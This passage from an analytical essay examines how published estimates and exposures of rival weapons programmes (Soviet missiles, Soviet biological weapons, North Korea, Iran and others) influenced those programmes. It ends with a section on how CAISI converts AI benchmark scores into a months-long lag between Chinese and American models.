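But the shortage existed with or without the speech. The United States had also backed an invasion of Cuba in April 1961 and was still trying to overthrow Fidel Castro, and it was placing nuclear missiles in Turkey, close to Soviet territory. In his memoirs, Khrushchev put the defence of Cuba first and mentioned the balance of power as a further gain. Even if Gilpatric had kept quiet, American leaders would have acted on what they privately knew, for example by standing firmer over Berlin, and Khrushchev would have learned that his bluff no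 longer worked. The speech probably embarrassed him and may have hurried him, but the evidence doesn't show that he would have kept the missiles at home without it.

Nine days after Gilpatric spoke, the Soviet Union exploded the largest nuclear bomb ever tested. Khrushchev had announced the test on 17 October, four days before the speech, so the decision to hold it was not a reply to Gilpatric.

The same caution applies to the large Soviet build-up that followed. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig 2008) lists 1,254 Soviet ICBMs in 1970. Soviet engineers were flight-testing the successor to their first ICBM before Gilpatric spoke. The Soviet Union then faced hundreds of new American missiles and was humiliated when it backed down over Cuba. Soviet leaders probably would not have accepted such a large disadvantage even if Washington had never mentioned it in public.

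### The dispute of the 1970s

In 1974 Albert Wohlstetter, an American nuclear strategist, compared past US forecasts of Soviet missile numbers with what the Soviet Union later deployed. He found that the forecasts had often been too low. This challenged the view that exaggerated American estimates drove the arms race, and it helped critics who thought the intelligence agencies were complacent. In 1976 the US government let an outside panel, known as Team B, reassess the agencies' data. The panel concluded that the Soviet Union was seeking the ability to destroy American forces in a first strike. Later official estimates came closer to this view and described the Soviet goal as the ability to "fight, survive, and win a nuclear war".

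Americans who shared the panel's fears warned of a coming "window of vulnerability" in which, they claimed, the Soviet Union could destroy about 90% of American ICBMs by firing as few as 210 of its own 1,400.

Podvig compared the American estimates with the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party's leadership on the defence industry. The table gives accuracy as the radius within which half the warheads land, so a smaller number means a more accurate missile. Silo hardness is the blast pressure, in pounds per square inch (psi), that a missile's underground launcher can survive.

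| | American estimate | Soviet records |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the first missiles with several independently aimed warheads | 470 m, later 400 m | 650–700 m |
| Accuracy of the improved versions in service from 1979 | 220–280 m | 350–430 m |
| Hardness of missile silos | 5,000 psi, in some estimates 15,000–25,000 | At most 1,500 psi, and 150 or less for about 40% of silos |
| ICBM warheads | About 10,000 by 1988 | Plan for 6,200–6,500 |

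The agencies lowered their first accuracy figure for the missiles from 470 to 400 metres after Team B challenged it. The first figure had already overstated the missiles' accuracy, so the revision increased the error.

Errors of this size matter because a silo survives a near miss. Let R be the distance within which a warhead destroys a silo, and let C be the accuracy as defined above. If the warhead works, a standard formula gives its chance of destroying the silo as

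1 − 0.5^((R/C)²)

Suppose R is 300 metres and the attacker aims two warheads at each silo. The attack would destroy about 86% of the silos if C were 250 metres, 54% if C were 400 metres, and 22% if C were 700 metres. In 1981 US intelligence thought a well-executed Soviet attack with two warheads per silo could destroy 75 to 80% of the silos. Podvig calculates that the Soviet force only just reached that level in 1991.

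The Kataev papers are limited as evidence because they are one official's collection of documents and notes. Their accuracy figures also come from test flights shorter than the flight to the United States, so the missiles may have been even less accurate in an attack.

Wohlstetter and Podvig can both be right because they examined different forecasts. The ones Wohlstetter examined underestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union would build in the 1960s, while the ones Podvig examined overestimated how well later missiles worked and how many warheads they would carry. American intelligence could count silos in satellite photographs, but missile accuracy and silo hardness were much more difficult to observe.

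Moscow certainly knew what Americans were saying. It denied seeking a first-strike capability or military superiority, but its denials had almost no effect on the American debate. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Soviet Military Power* (1981), the Pentagon declassified a large amount of intelligence that year for a booklet on Soviet forces, which it released simultaneously in the United States and abroad. The Soviet Defence Ministry replied the next year with its own booklet, mostly about American forces.

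The American claims had no visible effect on the size of the Soviet programme. Soviet leaders had settled its main lines in an internal debate that ended in the early 1970s. Development of the improved missiles began in 1976, and Team B did not report until that December. The force in Podvig's tables adds up to roughly 6,000 to 6,500 ICBM warheads in 1985, close to the original plan. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union was also developing a guided warhead that would have made its missiles much more accurate. It considered deploying the warhead but never did, which would be odd if it were planning a first strike. Podvig attributes the build-up mainly to the inertia of the Soviet military industry. For example, Soviet leaders approved three new missiles at once largely to satisfy competing design bureaus.

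It is less clear whether Moscow reacted to the American weapons that followed. The alarm about the window of vulnerability helped to justify two new American missiles, the MX and the Trident II. In 1983 the Soviet Union decided to develop two missiles with an accuracy of about 220 metres, which the Americans had thought its missiles already had years earlier. It did so after the American build-up had started, but the decision also fits the usual Soviet practice of replacing one generation of missiles with the next. Moscow had good reason to worry about its own vulnerability, because in 1979 it could expect only about 300 of its ICBMs to survive an American first strike, and fewer as American missiles improved. It put a lot of effort into mobile missiles, which are harder to hit, but it had been developing those since the 1960s.

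Evidence about Soviet intentions also contradicts Team B. According to the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, a Soviet Defence Ministry study concluded in 1968 that Moscow could not win a nuclear war even if it struck first. Former officials could be making their old government look more peaceful than it was, and Podvig cautions that such testimony needs support from documents. He finds that support in documents on survivability, command systems and early warning. At the time, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Soviet Vulnerabilities* noted that no Soviet authority had endorsed the idea of a window of vulnerability.

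The American weapons programme continued after a presidential commission rejected the claim that had helped to justify it. The commission reported in 1983 that it was virtually impossible for a Soviet attack to disarm the United States, but still recommended deploying the MX missile in the same silos that had supposedly been too vulnerable.

### American disclosures meant to make Moscow spend

Governments can also publish claims about their own weapons to influence a rival's spending. When the US government described its own capabilities, Soviet officials had to decide how much to believe and how to respond, because the claims could be true, exaggerated or deliberately false. They would face the same problem with a foreign estimate of their own forces, so these cases are relevant here.

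Mahnken recommends that a government reveal weapons that its rival would need a long time and a lot of money to counter, and keep quiet about weapons that are cheap to counter. *Selective Disclosure* (Mahnken, 2021), a short article based on an earlier report, presents the unveiling of two stealth aircraft, the F-117 and the B-2, as a successful use of this approach. Stealth aircraft are hard to detect by radar, so they threatened to make much of the Soviet air defence network useless.

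His evidence is that the Soviet military increased its air defence budget by 8% a year after the United States deployed the F-117. The aircraft became operational in October 1983, but the Pentagon didn't unveil it until November 1988. If the budget rose soon after deployment, the unveiling can't explain the increase, though earlier publicity might. An aviation magazine reported on American stealth research in 1975, and Defense Secretary Harold Brown announced in 1980 that the United States was developing the technology. Soviet intelligence also had secret sources, including an American engineer who sold Moscow information about the B-2's radar.

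The Soviet Union might have increased its spending anyway. It spent more on air defence than on nuclear weapons from 1945 to the early 1960s, and air defence still received about 15% of the military budget later. Brown announced the stealth programme during an election campaign, partly to deflect criticism of the decision to cancel the B-1 bomber, and the programme was about to need a budget too large to hide. His announcement therefore doesn't look like a plan to exploit the Soviet tendency to spend heavily on air defence.

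An older case supports Mahnken better. The Soviet Union developed the MiG-25 interceptor and the SA-5 anti-aircraft missile, both very expensive, in response to American plans for aircraft that would fly very high and fast. The United States never deployed most of those aircraft and instead sent its bombers in at low altitude, where the new weapons were of little use. The Soviet Union did waste money, but Mahnken doesn't claim that the United States set out to cause the mistake.

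The United States tried to mislead the Soviet Union about missile defence. In 1983 and 1984 the US Army tested an interceptor meant to hit an incoming warhead. The organisers planned to blow up the target if the interceptor came close, so that a near miss would look like a hit. The first three interceptors missed by too much for the trick to work. For the fourth test, the organisers removed the explosives but made the target easier for the interceptor's sensors to find. This time it hit. The Pentagon later ended the deception programme, partly because exposure would have damaged the American reputation for superior technology.

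The tests belonged to the same effort as the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the research programme on ballistic missile defence that President Reagan announced in March 1983. Mahnken thinks that SDI had a marked effect on Soviet leaders. He quotes Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, who recalled that they treated Reagan's statement as "a real threat". This evidence is about SDI in general, so it doesn't show that the rigged test made any difference.

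Physics Today's *The Strategic Offense Initiative* observes that most writing on SDI has relied on American sources. Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* uses the Kataev papers to reconstruct the Soviet side. In July 1985 Soviet leaders approved two large groups of research projects, one on ground-based missile defence and one on space weapons. Many of the projects were years old, so the decision was less of a costly reaction, of the kind Mahnken describes, than it looks. The defence industry had packaged old projects with new ones as an answer to SDI, and included the Mir space station and ordinary communication satellites, probably to secure their funding. SDI made it easier for Soviet weapons designers to get money, as one would expect if foreign programmes affect a target through its domestic politics.

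Soviet scientists also assessed the American programme themselves. A commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov concluded that even prototypes of laser and particle-beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000. After the Reykjavik summit of October 1986, at which Reagan refused to limit SDI, the Soviet leadership asked for ways to defeat a missile defence without copying it. The engineers proposed decoys, missiles that finished their powered flight sooner, and missiles that rotated so that a laser could not heat one spot for long. Most of these measures used proven technology and were relatively cheap. The Soviet Union kept them as contingency plans and never deployed them.

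The Soviet reaction included some restraint. The defence industry had rushed to prepare a test spacecraft for a future laser weapon, to show that it could build complex systems in space. In February 1987 officials cancelled all the experiments on board that resembled weapons tests, because these might have weakened their position in arms control talks. The spacecraft failed to reach orbit that May, and work on its successor had stopped by September.

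Dobrynin's recollection and Podvig's documents are compatible, because leaders can worry about a threat and still find a cheap answer to it, though the documents are better evidence of what the Soviet Union did. SDI caused some extra Soviet spending between 1985 and 1987, but the country then avoided most of the expensive race that the programme's supporters hoped for. Mahnken himself doubts that provoking a rival into costly projects would work as well against China, whose economy is much larger relative to that of the United States than the Soviet Union's was.

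### Reactions to estimates and to weapons

In these cases, a country clearly reacted to a published estimate of its own forces only twice. Germany disclosed its early contracts and completion dates in 1909 and 1910, and the Soviet Defence Ministry published its booklet in 1982. Both were public replies, and neither involved building faster or hiding more. Khrushchev's decision to send missiles to Cuba may be a third example, but it has several other plausible causes.

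Targets reacted more strongly to weapons than to estimates, though an estimate was rarely the main reason for those weapons. SDI comes closest to a complete chain from estimate to weapon to reaction. Podvig thinks that fears about the window of vulnerability helped to make the programme possible, and Soviet leaders approved their July 1985 projects partly in response to SDI. The American missile build-up of the 1960s probably had a much larger effect on Soviet building, but the missile gap accounts for only part of that build-up. Germany passed no new naval law until three years after Britain ordered its eight dreadnoughts, and a diplomatic crisis came in between.

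These races are a weaker test of the effect on secrecy because Germany had admitted that it was building ships, and the Soviet Union had admitted that it was building missiles. A government has much more to hide when it denies that a programme exists, as Moscow did with its biological weapons.

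## Secret weapons programmes that were exposed

Accusing a government of running a weapons programme that it denies having matters even if the details are wrong, because the government learns that the secret is out and has to decide whether to stop, move the work, keep lying or carry on in the open. The accuser can publish what it knows or raise the matter privately with that government. Either way, the government learns that it has been found out, but a private accusation doesn't alert legislators, newspapers or other countries. Comparing public and private accusations helps to show whether publication itself makes a difference.

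### Soviet biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. Leitenberg writes in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that Britain's draft provided for inspections, but the Americans and Soviets removed them. A few months before signing, the Soviet leadership had approved a massive expansion of its own programme. The programme eventually had 40 to 50 research, development and production sites, some of them run by Biopreparat, an agency that posed as a civilian drug developer.

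The first big clue for outsiders was an outbreak of anthrax in the city of Sverdlovsk in 1979, downwind of a military laboratory. The United States asked about it publicly the following year, and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union moved its anthrax production from Sverdlovsk to Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. It might have done so even without the American questions, because the leak had killed dozens of people in a large city.

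Later American protests were private. The US State Department's *Demarche to Soviets on the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC)* (1989), a cable to the embassy in Moscow, shows that an American arms control official called in a Soviet diplomat on 16 May 1989. That October Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a major Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and described the whole system to the British, who privately told the Americans.

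Soviet officials guessed what Pasechnik would reveal and began arguing about it before anyone confronted them. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) traces the argument through the Kataev papers, the collection Podvig used for Soviet missiles. In December 1989 senior officials decided to keep blaming natural causes for the Sverdlovsk outbreak. In January the Foreign Ministry proposed telling the West that an investigation was under way and exchanging some information with the United States. Defence Minister Dmitri Yazov objected that an exchange would contradict the Soviet Union's past claims that it had never had biological weapons. The Foreign Ministry gave way the next day. Years of denial had made even a small disclosure difficult, much as Admiral Tirpitz's earlier denials had left the British unwilling to believe his admission in 1909.

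On 14 May 1990 the British and American ambassadors delivered a joint protest in Moscow about the Soviet biological weapons programme. Secretary of State James Baker gave Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze a paper on the programme three days later, and President Bush raised it with Mikhail Gorbachev at Camp David in June. In August Shevardnadze replied, using talking points that a group of officials had prepared, that the Soviet Union had no biological weapons. Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen such approaches by July 1991, none of which succeeded.

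The programme did change in this period, however. *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999) describes this from inside Biopreparat, where Ken Alibek was first deputy chief. In the spring of 1990 Alibek told his superior that Pasechnik's defection had left the agency vulnerable to American pressure, and that giving up weapons would help it get medical and defensive work. He drafted a decree ending its offensive work, but when his superior showed him the approved text on 5 May, somebody had added a paragraph ordering the agency to keep all its facilities ready for production. His superior remarked that everyone could now do what they wanted.

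After Vladimir Pasechnik defected from Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons agency, in 1989, his colleague Ken Alibek ordered the Stepnogorsk plant to destroy a chamber for explosive tests. Alibek had to threaten the plant's director with dismissal before work began. Vector, an institute in Siberia that worked on viruses, converted some of its largest buildings to civilian use by the end of 1990. But Vector also went ahead with a new building for growing dangerous viruses, and one of Alibek's colleagues authorised railway cars for mobile production plants. In 1990 a state planner had 300 million roubles for the agency and complained that Alibek hadn't given him enough programmes to spend it on. On this evidence, Pasechnik's defection slowed part of the work and may have pushed another part into forms that inspectors would find harder to spot. Alibek's account of his own role needs some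 caution, because he defected himself in 1992 and had reason to present himself as the man who tried to stop the programme.

If the joint protest took place on 14 May, as Hoffman says, it came nine days after the decree and can't have caused it. Leitenberg dates the protest to mid-March, which would make a connection possible. The May date is more likely to be right, because a Soviet deputy minister took notes of the meeting and a Politburo member wrote to Gorbachev about the programme on 15 May. Alibek attributes the decree to the defection and the pressure he expected to follow. He also mentions a reorganisation of the ministry above Biopreparat, which gave him his opening, and the KGB head's wish to close the programme. Soviet leaders had been discussing destroying their stockpiles since November 1986, though the destruction apparently didn't begin until late 1989.

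The private protests led to the first American and British visits to Soviet sites, in January 1991, but the visits made the inspectors more suspicious. Public admission achieved little more. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin, under American pressure, acknowledged the programme and promised to abolish it, but he left the officers who ran it in their posts. The Spectator (1993), which named Pasechnik in the British press for the first time, reported signs that the officers were disobeying Yeltsin's order. Russia agreed in September 1992 to open its military laboratories, then let the talks on access fail. Leitenberg writes that the three main military sites remain closed. Western governments gained access to the civilian plants, largely through programmes that paid to convert them to peaceful work.

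### Did an American deception encourage the Soviet programme?

President Nixon publicly ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969. For more than a year afterwards, American agencies used a double agent to tell Soviet intelligence that the programme was continuing in secret. According to Leitenberg, the White House and the CIA discovered the deception only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year. The Soviet leadership approved an expansion of its own biological weapons programme at the end of 1971.

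Garthoff (2000), in *Polyakov's Run*, raised the possibility that an American intelligence deception had backfired. According to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas contend in their 2012 history of the Soviet biological weapons programme that Soviet officials increased anthrax production because they falsely believed the United States was doing the same, and that this belief may have led to a massive expansion. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the Federation of American Scientists' review of the same book, describes a more cautious claim, that the deception may have reinforced something Soviet officials already believed.

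The cautious version fits the dates better. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today’s Russia*, mentions a secret decree of August 1967 that reviewed the evidence of an extensive American programme and called for Soviet preparations to match it. The United States did have such a programme then, and the false messages about its continuation had not begun. Zilinskas explains the later expansion mainly by the ambitions of Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who wanted the state to invest in genetic engineering. Soviet biology had fallen far behind after decades under Trofim Lysenko, who had persuaded Stalin to ban genetics. Ovchinnikov reportedly told colleagues that the party's leaders would pay nothing for ten new drugs but would fully support a weapon. Zilinskas thinks Ovchinnikov probably argued that the American military would use the new techniques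 to make deadlier germs. A general, Yefim Smirnov, supported him.

Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992 never mention the deception, but they were written long after the decision and can't show why Soviet leaders made it. Whatever its source, the belief in a hidden American programme lasted. Around 1990 Alibek asked two Soviet intelligence officers to find it. They named Plum Island, a quarantine station for animals, and a site in Illinois that the Americans had abandoned in the 1950s. Alibek writes that he still could not believe his country's main rival had no such programme.

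This case shows how an imagined rival could be useful to a scientist looking for money, and why Nixon's announcement reassured Moscow so little. Kydd's argument that restraint only works if the rival can see it applies well here, because the treaty gave neither side a way to check. However, the case isn't a test of published estimates, because it centres on a false report that a government spread about its own weapons.

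### North Korea's uranium

Under the Agreed Framework of 1994, North Korea shut down the reactors that could supply it with plutonium for bombs. In return, the United States promised two safer reactors, and heavy fuel oil until they were ready. The Arms Control Association's *North Korea Admits Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* points out that the agreement didn't specifically mention uranium enrichment, the other main route to a bomb, though a secret enrichment programme would have broken other North Korean commitments.

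In early October 2002 the American diplomat James Kelly privately told North Korean officials that the United States knew they had a secret nuclear weapons programme. The State Department published the accusation on 16 October. Its spokesman said in *North Korean Nuclear Program* (Boucher, 2002) that the North Koreans had acknowledged the programme, blamed the United States and declared the Agreed Framework nullified. North Korea later denied having admitted anything.

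The agreement broke down within three months. Arms Control Association's *North Korea Chronology* dates the decision to suspend the oil deliveries to 14 November and attributes it to North Korea's acknowledgement. A week later, North Korea called this a breach and blamed the United States for the agreement's "collapse", as the Arms Control Association reported at the time. On 29 November the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, asked North Korea to clarify the reports about enrichment, but it refused. On 12 December, according to PBS NewsHour's *North Korea to Reopen Nuclear Project* (2002), North Korea announced that it would reopen its nuclear complex. It expelled the inspectors at the end of the month and left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January. By April 2003 it claimed to have nearly finished extracting plutonium from 8,000 used fuel rods, which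 had been stored under inspection since 1994. It tested a bomb in October 2006.

Here, exposing the programme probably did speed up the work, because of how the accuser's government responded. The Americans and their partners cut off the oil because of the enrichment programme, and North Korea tied its restart to that loss. Publication played a smaller part. If the State Department's account is right, North Korean officials had already declared the agreement nullified in the private meeting, before the public knew about the programme.

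The agreement was also faltering by then. The first of the promised reactors was due in 2003 but wasn't expected before 2008. NTI, an American nuclear-security organisation, notes that North Korea had been reluctant to accept inspections since January 2002, when President Bush included it in an "axis of evil". North Korea might have restarted anyway, but it would have had a weaker excuse, and the inspectors might have stayed longer.

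In November 2002 the CIA told Congress that North Korea was building a uranium enrichment plant that could supply two or more bombs a year, perhaps as early as the middle of the decade. By February 2007 American intelligence agencies were less certain, and an official told the Senate that they had only moderate confidence that the enrichment effort was continuing. In November 2010 North Korea showed a visiting American scientist, Siegfried Hecker, a modern hall that his hosts said held 2,000 centrifuges for enriching uranium.

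The Americans seem to have been right that North Korea wanted to enrich uranium, but too confident about how soon it would succeed. The error mattered a great deal for policy because the uranium plant was years away, while the plutonium already existed and was under inspection. By ending the deal over uranium, the United States lost its ability to monitor the plutonium, which was the faster route to a bomb. An estimate with an honest range of dates might have made it easier to argue for continuing the oil shipments while confronting North Korea about enrichment.

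### Natanz and Fordow

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed at a press conference in Washington that Iran was building a secret nuclear site at Natanz, which turned out to be an enrichment plant. IAEA inspectors visited in February 2003. That October Iran agreed with Britain, France and Germany to suspend enrichment and accept closer inspection.

US intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that Iran had stopped its work on nuclear weapons in the autumn of 2003. They counted weapon design and secret uranium enrichment as part of that work, but not the enrichment plant Iran had by then declared. They attributed the halt mainly to international scrutiny and pressure after the exposure of Iran's undeclared work. Few if any governments have published a more direct judgement that exposure slowed a programme.

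The US invasion of Iraq could instead explain why Iran stopped its weapons programme. The United States had invaded in March 2003, supposedly over weapons of mass destruction, and had troops on Iran's border when Iran stopped. The exposure and the invasion could easily have worked together, because the exposure gave Iran's enemies a reason to attack and the invasion made an attack believable. Iran could also stop without losing much, since it could keep its enrichment equipment, avoid a referral to the UN Security Council and talk to the Europeans about trade.

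The halt wasn't complete, either. In 2015 the IAEA concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to building a bomb before the end of 2003 and had continued some activities afterwards, but it found no credible sign of any after 2009. Enrichment resumed in 2006, after the talks with the Europeans failed. A government that judged Iran only by its declared plants would have seen a pause of two or three years and missed the longer, possibly lasting, stop in weapons work.

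While its declared programme was growing, Iran was also building another enrichment plant, Fordow, inside a mountain near the city of Qom. Iran told the IAEA about it on 21 September 2009. Four days later the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced that they had known about the site for years. Iran had probably found out that they knew, which pushed it into a reluctant disclosure before anyone had published anything.

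Iran said it wanted a protected site at Fordow because of threats to bomb its other plants. Natanz was by then publicly known and under inspection, so an attacker would know where to aim. If that was Iran's reason, Fordow is the best example of exposure leading a government to hide and harden its work. But the IAEA cited satellite images of construction at Fordow between 2002 and 2004, while Iran said it decided only in 2007 to put enrichment there. If Iran meant the site for enrichment from the start, it may have begun building it at about the time Natanz was exposed, or even before.

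After Fordow was exposed, Iran let inspectors in but kept the site, and by early 2012 it was enriching uranium there to 20%, well above the level most power reactors need. Iran stopped enriching uranium at Fordow only under the 2015 nuclear deal, in exchange for sanctions relief, and resumed in 2019 after the United States had left the deal. American aircraft bombed the site in June 2025.

### Iraq, South Africa and the price of hiding

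Iraq's nuclear programme became more secretive after it was attacked. In June 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, a reactor near Baghdad that France had supplied and the IAEA inspected. Saddam Hussein then set up a much larger secret programme to enrich uranium, with thousands of staff. Inspectors learned how large it was only after Iraq's defeat in 1991. Historians disagree about how close Iraq had come to deciding to build weapons before the raid. Either way, the raid destroyed the part of the programme that outsiders could see, and most of the later work was hidden from them. The programme ended after 1991 under intrusive inspections and severe sanctions.

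South Africa came closer to keeping its secret. In August 1977 the Soviet Union noticed what looked like a nuclear test site in the Kalahari desert, told the United States and then announced it publicly. Under heavy diplomatic pressure, South Africa abandoned the test and denied that it had planned one. This stopped the most visible part of its programme, but the country went on to build six bombs. It took them apart around 1990 and admitted to them only in 1993.

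In *Seeking the Bomb* (2022), the political scientist Vipin Narang classifies states by how they pursue nuclear weapons. Some sprint, building openly and as fast as they can, some shelter behind a powerful ally that tolerates the programme, and some hide. Hiders fear attack or coercion if they are discovered, so they accept slower progress to keep the programme secret. They scatter their sites, employ fewer people and avoid large plants that satellites can find. In Narang's account, South Africa was the only hider to finish a weapon.

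Exposing a secret weapons programme can speed it up, because secrecy slows the work. Suppose a state would need ten years to build a weapon in secret and five in the open. After four years in secret, it has done 40% of the work and has six years left. If someone then exposes the programme and nobody stops it, the state no longer has a reason to work slowly and can finish in three. So exposing a programme without a plan for the following years can halve the time that remains. North Korea's behaviour in 2003 resembles this, although it rushed its plutonium programme, which outsiders already knew about.

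If the exposed state expects an attack or crippling sanctions before the three years are over, it may instead stop, as Iran seems to have done with its weapons work in 2003, or try to hide the programme again somewhere better protected.

### When an accuser keeps quiet

A government that discovers a secret programme may have good reasons not to publish what it knows. Carnegie and Carson (2018) modelled a well-informed state that learns that country A has broken a rule, such as the ban on new nuclear weapons programmes. If the state tells the world, A may come under pressure to stop. But country B may then break the rule too, either because A now threatens it or because B concludes that violations are more common and have milder consequences than it thought.

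A simplified version of B's choice shows why. Let b be what B would gain from arming whatever A does, d the additional gain if A is armed, and Ω the value B places on keeping to the rule. If B thinks there is a probability p that A is armed, it will arm when

b + pd > Ω

With b at 2, d at 6 and Ω at 5, B doesn't start a programme as long as it thinks the chance that A has one is below 50%. Rumours that put the chance at 30% don't change B's decision, but a published finding that A certainly has a programme leads B to start its own. In the model, the well-informed state therefore keeps quiet when it can't make A stop and B would follow A's example, and publishes otherwise.

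Carnegie and Carson tested this on declassified American documents about nuclear programmes since 1968. They found that the United States concealed what it knew in five cases: Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa, and Iraq before 1990. Israel is the clearest case, because by 1969 American officials believed that it had a weapon and that nothing would make it give the weapon up. They worried that Egypt and other Arab states would seek weapons or Soviet protection, and that countries as distant as India and Japan would take note. That year Henry Kissinger wrote that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". President Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir reached an understanding that Israel would neither test nor announce a bomb.

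The policy was meant to slow other countries down, but it gave Israel no reason to slow down itself. It also has a drawback similar to one in Bas and Coe's model of preventive war, in which an estimator grows more suspicious the longer it hears nothing. If other countries know that the United States sometimes covers up a violation, they will be less reassured when they hear of none.

An accuser may also want to protect its sources. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) discusses when a state should reveal a military capability that depends on secrecy. In the 1960s the US Navy could secretly track Soviet missile submarines. After a spy ring revealed this, the Soviet Union made its submarines quieter, and the US needed years to regain part of its tracking ability. In 1983, by contrast, the Reagan administration revealed that it could listen to Soviet air defence radio, to prove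 that Moscow was lying about having shot down a Korean airliner. The US had other ways to collect such information, and changing the whole Soviet system would have been slow and expensive.

*Conceal or Reveal* (Green and Long, 2019) argues that states are generally more likely to reveal a capability if they could replace it and if the adversary may be unable to counter it. The same reasoning applies to evidence about a rival. An estimator can publish a satellite photograph of a building fairly safely, because the target can't easily move the building and already knows about satellites. Publishing a detail that only a few people in a laboratory knew is much riskier, because the target will look for the person who talked. Britain and America's discretion about Pasechnik is harder to explain this way, because he was already in Britain and Moscow knew he had gone. The two governments probably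 cared more about not damaging Gorbachev.

A further danger, which Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) debate in *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks*, is that a revealed technology may spread. For example, the United States released reports on its old germ bomblets in the 1960s and 1970s, and the Federation of American Scientists notes that one Soviet bomblet closely resembled an American design. A public estimate of a rival's AI capabilities could also help a technology spread if it explained in detail how the rival had solved a problem that others were still working on.

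### Disclosure as a threat

Some governments publish intelligence about a rival's activity to make the rival stop it. Riemer and Sobelman (2023) call this *coercive disclosure*. Their main case is Israel's campaign to stop Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, from making its rockets more accurate. In September 2018 Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu showed the UN General Assembly pictures of three sites in Beirut where he said the work was going on. Israel later claimed that Hezbollah had closed them. But in 2019 and 2020 Israel published the locations of more sites, so the project had either moved or never depended on the first three. Each disclosure probably delayed the work without ending it.

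Publishing the location of a rival's secret weapons site implies a threat to attack it, and spares the accuser from having to attack at once. Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu's *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* gives two other reasons for a state to reveal one of its own secret weapons in a crisis: to lower the risk that brinkmanship gets out of control, or to make up for weakness on the battlefield.

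### What made exposed programmes stop

Two of the cases Carnegie and Carson describe are easy to compare, because the United States exposed both programmes but only one country backed down. In 1975 American officials learned that South Korea was trying to build a nuclear bomb. They privately lobbied its nuclear suppliers, leaked the story to newspapers, and threatened to cut $225 million a year in military aid. South Korea depended on the United States for its defence and much of its trade. It suspended talks on buying a plutonium plant in January 1976 and the whole weapons programme that December.

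Brazil didn't need the United States nearly as much, and West Germany and China were helping it. American officials expected Brazil to resist their pressure, and it did. The pressure annoyed Brazil and its neighbour Argentina enough to bring them closer together on nuclear matters. By the time Brazil dismantled the programme in 1990, the two countries had been reassuring each other in their own talks for years.

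Libya's case suggests that an accuser can get results without going public first. American and British officials held secret talks with Muammar Gaddafi's government during 2003, and in October they intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Gaddafi gave up his weapons programmes in December, and only then did the public learn of the talks. His government, like Iran's, had just seen the invasion of Iraq. It also wanted sanctions lifted, which the United States could offer.

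Judging by these cases, whether an accusation is public or private probably does not decide the outcome. Quiet pressure worked on South Korea and Libya but mostly failed on the Soviet Union, which had a large nuclear arsenal and a military that lied to its own leaders. After public exposure, Iran paused its programme and North Korea accelerated its own. In the successful cases, the accuser controlled something the target needed, and the target could expect to keep or obtain it by stopping. In North Korea's case, the accuser withdrew its side of a bargain before it had an alternative in place.

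Inspection can show when a government has stopped its weapons programme, which makes a bargain worth offering, but it can't make a government want to stop. It also affects where a government builds next. Iraq after 1981 and Iran after 2002 both had reason to build away from the sites inspectors already visited. Inspectors therefore did best where they could follow the work to undeclared sites, as in Iraq after 1991.

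The threat of force is the least predictable of these influences. It probably contributed to Iran's decision to halt its nuclear weapons programme in 2003, but Iran says it also built the Fordow enrichment plant under a mountain because of that threat.

Selection effects make all these cases less informative than they look. If a country quietly dropped a programme after a private warning, the programme may never have become known, so the record is likely to understate how well private warnings work. It is also likely to overstate how well publicity works, because the United States already believed it could make the target comply in six of the eight cases it publicised, by Carnegie and Carson's count. If the publicised programmes stopped more often than the ones it kept quiet about, the difference would mostly reflect which cases American officials chose to expose.

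## How Chinese AI is measured against American AI

Estimates published in 2026 put the best Chinese or open-weight models anywhere from a couple of weeks to ten months behind the best American ones. The range is this wide even though Chinese AI looks easier to estimate than secret weapons programmes were. Chinese developers let anyone download many of their best models, whereas outsiders estimating weapons programmes had to rely on defectors, satellite photographs and intercepted shipments.

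### How CAISI turns test scores into months

For its May 2026 report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI borrowed a method from exam marking called item response theory. It treats each AI model as a student with a hidden ability θ and each task as a question with a hidden difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI fitted its estimates of model ability and test difficulty to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It gave equal weight to five fields: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. On its scale, a model with a 400-point lead has ten times the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. So on a task that GPT-5.5 solves 90% of the time, DeepSeek V4 Pro should succeed about 39% of the time.

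To convert these scores into a lag in months, CAISI plots them against release dates and draws a straight line through each country's record-setting models. The lag is how much earlier American models reached the level of the Chinese ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was released about 8 months earlier, and the two countries' lines were also roughly 8 months apart.

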